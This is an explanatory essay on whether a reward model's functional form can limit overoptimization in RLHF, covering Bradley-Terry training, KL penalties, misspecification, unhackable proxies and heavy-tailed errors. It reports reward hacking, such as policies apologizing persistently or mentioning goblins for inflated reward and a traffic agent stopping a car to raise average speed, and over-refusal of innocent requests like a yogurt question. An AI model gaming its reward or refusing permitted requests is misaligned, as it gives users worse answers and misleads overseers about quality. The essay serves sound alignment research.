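# Reward model architecture as a safeguard against overoptimization

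## How reward models work and what their functional form decides

A reward model, now nearly always a large neural network, gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of AI assistants use one because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In many current systems, an AI makes some of the choices instead of a person, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

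The score only approximates what people want. If developers optimize it hard enough, the policy starts to produce responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers can respond by collecting more data, stopping training earlier, or retraining the reward model as the policy changes. They can also change the reward model's functional form, the formula or network structure that turns a response into a score, in the hope that its errors will be harder to exploit.

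### From preference pairs to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To turn such pairs into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing through gives

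$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the implied probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Had the annotator picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.70, and the next training step would have pushed the two scores strongly towards each other. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give exactly the same losses, so the data only determine score differences between responses to the same prompt. The loss also never reaches zero. At a gap of 5 it is about 0.007, and a wider gap would lower it further, so the formula doesn't limit how large a score can get.

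The standard network for computing $r$ has few parts. Developers take a pretrained language model (the backbone), remove the layer that predicts the next token, and feed in the prompt and response as one text. They keep the hidden vector at the last token, because in a model that reads left to right only that position depends on the whole text. A linear head multiplies each entry of this vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, which yields a single number:

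$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y).$$

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ is large. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, list 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. They also note that if $\phi$ is fixed, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on the differences $\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)$. In practice, training usually adjusts the backbone too, so only the last step is linear, and the score as a whole can depend on the text in very complicated ways.

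Reward models can also take other forms. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities that two language models assign to the response. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a generative reward model produces a written judgement.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample $n$ responses from the policy, score them all, keep the top one. This changes no weights. Reinforcement learning does change them, raising the probability of responses that score well, and developers normally add a term that holds the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

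$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become, averaged over the responses the new policy produces. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalizing constant. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that the reward model overrates by 3 points therefore gets about 400 times the weight it should have relative to correctly scored responses.

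KL divergence is also the usual measure of optimization pressure. The standard formula for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. The measure is convenient but rough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, and they warn against using KL to compare different optimization methods. A policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because it left the true reward at any given KL unchanged. They note that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

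Measuring the damage from optimization requires a standard for judging responses. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score is the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. The policy optimizes the score of one of these smaller models, called the proxy reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

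The gold reward should fall somewhat short of the score from any imperfect proxy, because picking the highest score also favors errors that inflate it. But if the errors were independent noise, and both the noise and the gold reward were normally distributed, the gold reward would keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy reward. With equal variances, it would gain half a point for each point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues use this result to argue that an actual fall must have some other source, for instance errors that are largest where the proxy reward is highest. A change of functional form would have to remove those errors to prevent the fall.

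In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how their reward model, after training on preference pairs, tended to score responses highly if they contained an apology. Reinforcement learning amplified the pattern. The policy earned inflated rewards by apologizing persistently, and the training run collapsed. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* also lists excessive apologizing among the typical symptoms of overoptimized early chat models.

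Deployed systems have shown milder versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, when outputs to the same problem were compared, the signal tended to favour those with the creature words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. This counts as reward hacking, since the behaviour earned reward nobody meant to give. It was overoptimization in the strict sense only if the answers got worse overall, and a single mention of a goblin may do no harm.

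### Expressing, finding and penalizing

People say that a reward model is "restricted" or "regularized" and may mean quite different things by it.

A reward model's functional form may be unable to express certain rewards. For example, a score that adds up one fixed weight per word has to value "sorry" equally everywhere, so it cannot represent the rule that an apology is good after a mistake and tiresome otherwise, however much data one collects. Likewise, a score that ends in a sigmoid cannot exceed 1. The set of functions that a form can express is its reward class, and a limit on the class holds no matter how training goes.

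Or they may mean that training tends to find some solutions rather than others. A network with billions of parameters can fit the same preference pairs in many ways. If apologies and corrected mistakes always occur together in the data, a reward for apologizing fits as well as a reward for correcting. Which one the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the pretraining, the starting weights and the training algorithm. The network can still represent the bad solution, so a different training run might find it.

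A penalty added to the loss, say on the size of the weights or on the correlation between score and length, is something else again. It leaves the class alone and makes some of its members more costly, by an amount that the developer sets and that a better fit to the data can outweigh. (The KL penalty from earlier acts on the policy and doesn't touch the reward model at all.)

Published methods often change several of these at once. Huang and colleagues propose a reward model whose head also takes in the policy's hidden states, but they add an entropy term to the loss and keep updating the head during reinforcement learning. With LLaMA3-8B as the policy, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, against 28.4% for the same algorithm with an ordinary reward model. Without the entropy term it reached 32.3%, and with the new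 head frozen it fell to 24.4%. The gain therefore can't be credited to the head's form alone.

### An early statement of the problem

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separate three questions: whether a reward model has the capacity to represent the right reward, whether its inductive biases let it learn that reward from a reasonable amount of data, and whether it then generalizes correctly. To show how this can fail, they reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The model's predicted reward rose while the actual game score plummeted.

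One proposed remedy is inductive bias, and reward modeling may need unusual kinds. Piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, illustrate why. A network built from these splits its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Far enough in any one direction, the input stays in a single region, where the score follows a straight line. Unless the slope is zero, the estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity on extreme inputs. This is awkward for a quantity meant to be maximized, because a feature associated with slightly higher reward inside the data can raise the estimate without limit outside it.

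The point needs updating for current architectures. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size. They prove that for infinitely wide networks without it, some training sets lead to unbounded expected outputs, and that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every finite training set. Small networks showed the same pattern, as those without layer normalization continued the local trend past the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off.

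They also show that some normalized networks fit the training data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs, so the reward class does not itself impose the bound. The bound comes from the inductive bias of gradient descent, which does not reach those networks from a standard starting point.

It is less clear how much of this applies to reward models. The theorem concerns networks that learn fixed numerical targets, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss has no such targets and keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores widens. Most language model backbones also normalize the hidden vector just before the head, so the score is bounded for any given set of weights. I'd put little weight on whether the score can grow to infinity.

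Best-of-n keeps the response that the reward model scores highest, so an error of a tenth of a point can make it select a bad response.

### The question, and why held-out accuracy does not answer it

To test whether one form of reward model loses less true ("gold") reward than another under the same optimization pressure, one can fit both to the same preference pairs, optimize the same starting policy against each, by the same method and to the same KL divergence, and compare the gold reward of the resulting policies. In the notation of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), $R(K)$ is the gold reward of a policy that maximizes the proxy within a KL budget $K$. It typically rises at first, roughly like $\sqrt{K}$, and falls beyond some $K^*$. A better form would have a higher $R(K)$, especially at large $K$. The height of the curve matters as well as the drop, because a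 reward model that gives every response the same score is impossible to exploit but also useless.

Comparing the two reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs is less expensive than running experiments of this kind, but it can miss errors that matter under optimization. Accuracy here is the share of preference pairs, set aside before training, in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It averages over typical responses, while optimization selects the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except for one response in a thousand, which is bad and which it places above all others. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so accuracy drops by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1000 sampling draws at least one such response, and therefore selects one, 63% of the time.

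Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by changing which responses are typical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's distribution. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) had found the effect in earlier text generators, where reinforcement learning amplified undesirable patterns even when the learned rewards did well on their own data.

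A recent example comes from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trained policies on varying mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness dominated, the policies refused innocent requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalized them. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct, so test pairs drawn only from such prompts would not have revealed it.

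However, Gao and colleagues found weak support for their conjecture that two reward models with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their mix of model size and data. Validation loss is a finer measure than accuracy because it also reflects how confident the model is in its wrong rankings. But all their reward models had the same form, a GPT-3 backbone with a scalar head. Held-out loss may well be a decent guide among models that extrapolate in similar ways, but changing the functional form changes how they extrapolate.

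## What a restricted class of reward functions can and cannot guarantee

Many functions in a large reward class fit the preference pairs, and some of them have spurious peaks, where they assign high rewards to responses that nobody compared. Optimization tends to find those peaks. Restricting the class leaves fewer functions that fit, and so fewer spurious peaks.

The true reward may lie outside the smaller class, in which case every function in the class is wrong somewhere and more data can't fix that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a broad version of this objection, arguing that limited model capacity is one reason why different behaviours get the same score, and that optimization amplifies the resulting blind spots. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task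 needs, so a coarse score can still be adequate.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length $L$, in hundreds of words, and equals $L - L^2/4$. Longer answers are better up to 200 words and worse after that. The training answers have lengths spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the reward class contains only straight lines. The least-squares slope is

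$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,\,L-L^2/4)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = 1-\frac14\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,L^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = 0.75,$$

because $\mathrm{Cov}(L,L^2)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ both equal 1/12 on this range. The intercept is 1/24. Within the training range the line looks excellent. It accounts for 99.3% of the variance in true reward, is never off by more than 0.042, and ranks every pair correctly. Outside the range, it fails:

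| Length $L$ | True reward | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 3.04 |
| 6 | −3.00 | 4.54 |

A policy that maximizes the line writes the longest answers it can. Unlimited data from the same range would leave the slope at 0.75, and a Bradley-Terry fit to preference pairs gives almost the same slope. Data from a wider range help only partly. With lengths spread over 0 to 6, the best-fitting line has slope −0.5, so the policy would write nothing and earn 0. A sloping line is always highest at one end of the range, so maximizing it never gives the best length, 2.

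Now suppose that shorter is better, with a true reward of $-L/5$, and that the developer has 100 labels with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2. Lengths again run from 0 to 1. A fitted line correctly slopes downward in about 99.8% of such datasets. A fitted quadratic ranks length 6 above length 0 in about 44% of them, because a slight bend is hard to tell from noise over so short a range, and by $L=6$ the squared term has grown to 36 times its size at $L=1$. More data would help here, but reducing the 44% to 2.5% would take roughly 17,000 labels. Restricting the model to a line removes the failure without making the fit less accurate, because the true reward is also a line.

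The developer can't easily tell these two situations apart from the training range alone.

### Errors that data cannot remove

The usual measure of how badly a class fits is its misspecification error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, define it as the smallest mean squared error that any function $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ can reach against the true reward $r^\star$:

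$$\varepsilon = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[(f(x,y)-r^\star(x,y))^2\big].$$

The average is over the responses in the data. For straight lines in the first length example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0003 on lengths from 0 to 1 and 0.45 on lengths from 0 to 6. So a class can be nearly perfect for the training data but unsuitable for the trained policy.

Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for regression on numerical ratings in which every term except $2\varepsilon$ shrinks as the dataset grows. They also identify a harmless kind of misspecification. If the class of reward functions gets wrong only a part of the reward that depends on the prompt and not on the response, regression on differences between responses to the same prompt removes the $2\varepsilon$ term. Bradley-Terry training also uses only such differences, so a reward model doesn't need to represent how hard or pleasant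 a prompt is.

What matters for a policy is the error on the responses it ends up producing. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the policy's loss by the largest error in any score difference, taken over all pairs of responses:

$$\max_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r^\star(y)-r^\star(y')\big)-\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\Big].$$

For the line with slope 0.75, this is 0.06 on lengths from 0 to 1 and 7.6 on lengths from 0 to 6. The actual loss at $L=6$ is 4.

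Collecting feedback during training doesn't remove the problem either if the class stays the same. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives a bound on total loss in which the misspecification term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the bound on the average loss per episode never falls to zero. Faulty feedback has a similar effect. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two possible rewards that differ only on a subset of contexts where the feedback is misleading. With a limited number of queries, no learner can reliably tell which reward is the true one. The learner can avoid the resulting loss if it can recognize those contexts and direct queries to them.

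### Proxies that can never mislead

One might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

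$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise it is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may overlook some differences as long as it never reverses one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot just picks a set of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that values all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

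Even in the safe cases, the proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order once the robot may randomize. For example, if the proxy ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere. Their proof uses visit counts, the expected number of times that a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for the count of action $a$ in state $s$. Then

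$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the visit count is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response. Total reward is therefore linear in the visit counts, however complicated the reward function, so each reward function can be pictured as an arrow in the space of counts. If two arrows point in different directions, some small change in the counts raises one total and lowers the other. If the policy set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all small changes to it, that change is available and the pair is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs in which one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically.

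No non-trivial unhackable proxy exists on the set of all policies that give every action some probability, as idealized language models do. The same is true of the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible, and of the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a proxy that treats some policies with different true rewards as equal but otherwise keeps the true reward's ranking. A simplification is a special case of an unhackable proxy, so no non-trivial simplification exists on these sets either.

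The proof does not depend on the reward model's functional form. A linear head, a sum of per-token scores and a very large network are all hackable on such a set of policies unless the trained reward is constant or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Unhackable proxies are possible in more cases when the set of policies is finite, as when a developer chooses among ten saved versions of a model. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem originally stated that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit-count vectors, there is a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Their proof gradually rotates the reward vector and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse.

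*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this result also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so a non-constant proxy either agrees with the true reward, and is equivalent to it, or reverses it, and is hackable. With more policies on one line, creating one tie makes all of them tie. The added condition excludes only degenerate sets of policies.

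Merging differences is harder than avoiding reversals. A simplification exists if no two policies in the finite set tie under the true reward, but existing ties can rule one out. In one environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 orderings of the four deterministic policies can be produced by any reward function. Forcing three of the policies to tie always made the reward constant. Even where a safe proxy exists, training is not guaranteed to find it.

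### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a restricted class of proxy reward functions that depend on only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes.

In one example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing the proxy drives diversity and well-being to zero and the other two to about 7.1 each, for a true utility of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give 20. As the proxy is optimized, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

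Their first theorem states that if optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The second gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Falling marginal benefits and rising costs are typical reasons the first condition holds.

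The result applies to every increasing proxy that omits an attribute, whether or not the proxy is linear and however carefully its attributes are chosen. However, the model assumes that utility and resource use both rise strictly with every attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. In practice, attributes often improve together. Making a chatbot's explanations more accurate may also make them clearer, and a policy would need some skill to raise one while sacrificing the other. Omitting an attribute may then do little harm with a weak optimizer and a lot with a strong one. The theorem describes the limit of optimization when trade-offs are unavoidable, and how soon a given system reaches that limit is an empirical question.

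Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model, even though both leave the proxy incomplete. If the system must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy gives real gains. Regularly updating the proxy can also help, provided the system changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources.

### Where the true reward turns down

The linearity in visit counts also lets us picture overoptimization geometrically. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) represents the possible visit counts as a solid with flat faces and each reward as a direction in it. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

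When a policy inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only continue along it. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may now fall. In two dimensions, it falls exactly when the direction perpendicular to the face lies between the directions of the two rewards. A smaller angle between the rewards leaves room for fewer such faces, and more optimization means hitting more of them.

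Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxy rewards in small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones. They built the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That is common enough to matter, but the rate depends on the chosen environments and proxies and shouldn't be taken as an estimate for language models.

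They also give a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$, optimization stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's vector. In their experiments, this prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle. Their method for maximizing worst-case reward is similarly cautious, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes a version for linear rewards.

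The functional form has no role in the geometry itself. Its possible contribution is a smaller angle, or a trustworthy upper bound on it.

### Low error without low regret

Held-out error doesn't provide such a bound, and a KL penalty doesn't fix this. Suppose all responses are equally good except one, which is 10 points worse and has probability 0.0001 in the data. If the reward model scores the others correctly but scores this one 10 points above them, its mean absolute error is only 0.002, yet with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces the bad response 69% of the time.

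Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general form of this in 2024, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret, the true reward a policy loses relative to the best policy. For a given data distribution that covers every possible input, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are some data distributions for which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to high regret. Similar problems persist with the regularization used in RLHF. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a two-response case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looks predictive in training.

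The reward class can make a difference here because the harmful reward model has to be in it. Suppose again that training lengths run from 0 to 1, and that the true reward lies in the class and the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 over that range. The error in the fitted reward difference between lengths 6 and 0 is then at most 0.21 for straight lines and 4.0 for quadratics, but has no limit for arbitrary functions.

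The same calculation works for any linear head on fixed features $\phi$. If the root-mean-square error on the data is $e$ and $\Sigma = \mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]$ is invertible, the error on a response $y$ is at most

$$e\,\sqrt{\phi(y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(y)}.$$

The square root is small for responses whose features resemble the data and large for those whose features extend in directions the data barely cover. This is the clearest guarantee a restricted class offers, but it requires that the true reward be linear in the features and that the features stay fixed, conditions that reward models for language usually don't meet. With thousands of dimensions, some directions will also have little data, and a policy can move along them.

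### Light and heavy tails

Restriction might also help by changing how extreme the errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error, and ask how fast the probability of a large error falls. An error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0,$$

that is, if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

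A KL penalty cannot keep the average error small if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the error $X$ satisfies $P(X>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\geq 1$ under the starting policy. Changing the policy so that 1% of its responses have an error above 1,000 raises the average error by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If instead 1 in 100,000 responses have an error above a million, the average error rises by at least as much, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $P(X>x)=e^{-x}$, either change requires a KL divergence of nearly 10, because extreme errors are much rarer under the starting policy.

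With heavy-tailed error, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL divergence while their true utility stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem says only that true utility doesn't improve, not that it collapses. The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think KL would more likely grow with the reward in ordinary RLHF. Bounding the reward, or making it light-tailed in any other way, rules these policies out.

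A chi-squared penalty, which punishes large probability increases much more severely than a KL penalty does, could also help. If the error has a finite standard deviation, its average increases by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the policy's chi-squared divergence.

Light-tailed error allows a better guarantee, under a strong assumption. If error and utility are independent and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also attributes the difference between useless and harmful overoptimization to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

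Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward model error is light-tailed in practice, using two open models of the time with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were approximately normal in most of their samples, including 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but the result for one set of random token sequences was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search all possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

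If the error is indeed light-tailed, something else must explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is dependence: whatever inflates the score also makes the response worse. (Heavier tails in OpenAI's models are another possibility.)

Even when the error averages zero at every level of quality, the favorable result can fail if the error depends on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal for responses with $V$ between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. Because the best responses have no error to raise their scores, extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of $V$ as 0, but it is actually 1, because a higher $V$ still makes an extreme score more likely within the mediocre group.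 They are still right that utility stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and work out two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, it keeps rising with the proxy, however goal and error are correlated. In any jointly normal model, the expected goal is a linear function of the proxy, so it can't rise and then fall. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires some other kind of dependence. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Optimization then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

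Tails depend on the reward class, so changing the functional form can rule out the heavy-tailed failure. It can't by itself rule out the dependent failure, in which the features that raise the score also lower the quality. In the length example, the linear reward's scores have no heavy tail, but it still gives its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

### How much worst cases tell us

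Skalse and colleagues' definition counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to produce either policy. They call this "arguably too strict." The definition also treats underrating a good policy the same as overrating a bad one, although underrating a good policy is usually harmless because training won't find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability means that a bad outcome is possible, and it takes experiments to find out how often it occurs.

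One can relax the definition by ignoring small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in an agent's model of its environment, and the same short argument works for rewards. If the total proxy reward and total true reward differ by at most $B$ for every policy, then no policy can score more than $B$ above another under the proxy and more than $B$ below it under the true reward. The bound for linear heads above could provide such a $B$ for a restricted class, under the same two conditions.

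Another relaxation compares the final policy with the one training started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. The paper proves that its corrected rewards avoid this, a kind of guarantee that the stricter definition almost never allows.

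The two definitions can disagree about the same reward model. In the first length example, the reward model's correlation with the true reward is above 0.99, and the starting policy's average true reward is 0.42. If answers are capped at 350 words, the longest still earns a true reward slightly above 0.42, so the reward model isn't hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it ranks a 350-word answer above a 200-word one. With a 400-word limit, the same reward model is hackable by both definitions.

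## Linear and rule-based rewards that were still exploited

A developer can write a reward by hand instead of learning it, most simply as a weighted sum of a few named features or a program that returns pass or fail. Both designs give very small reward classes, and neither has errors that come from learning. Anyone who reads the formula or program can tell what it rewards, but it can still leave out something people care about, as the proxies do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that such rewards are hackable on large policy sets, so the open questions are how often they are hacked in practice and what helps prevent it.

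### The same reward under a more capable policy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote proxy rewards by hand for simulated tasks such as traffic control, pandemic response and insulin dosing. They trained agents on these rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their policy networks, how finely they could choose actions, how noisy their observations were, and how long they trained. Most of the proxies led to reward hacking. The more capable agents typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones.

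In the traffic task, self-driving cars have to merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward combines commute time, acceleration and headway, the gap to the car in front. One proxy replaces commute time with velocity. Faster cars usually arrive sooner, but the average speed can also rise when one car is kept from arriving at all. Suppose ten cars approach the merge, and congestion holds them all to 15 metres per second if they all join. If one car stops and never joins, the other nine can travel at 25, and the average rises to 22.5 even with the stopped car counted as zero.

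A weak policy might never discover this. Pan and colleagues found that past some threshold of capability, the agent's behaviour sometimes changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer who sees the proxy and true rewards rise together for a weak policy therefore can't assume that they will do so for a stronger one. In response, Pan and colleagues proposed a task in which a monitor has to detect aberrant policies, and offered several baseline detectors.

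### Preparing for every correlated reward

Another response is to train the policy to do well under many possible true rewards, since the formula may be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tries this on several of the same tasks. It builds on the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour.

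Let $P$ be the proxy reward, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. The candidates for the true reward are all functions $R$ with the same mean and variance and a correlation of $r$ with the proxy:

$$\mathcal R_r=\big\{R:\ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R\,P]=r\big\}.$$

The policy then maximizes its reward under the worst candidate:

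$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R_r}\ \mathbb E_\pi[R].$$

The paper solves the inner problem with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same answer. One can write any candidate as $R = rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $P$ under the reference policy. Only $Z$ can vary, and the worst $Z$ is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did.

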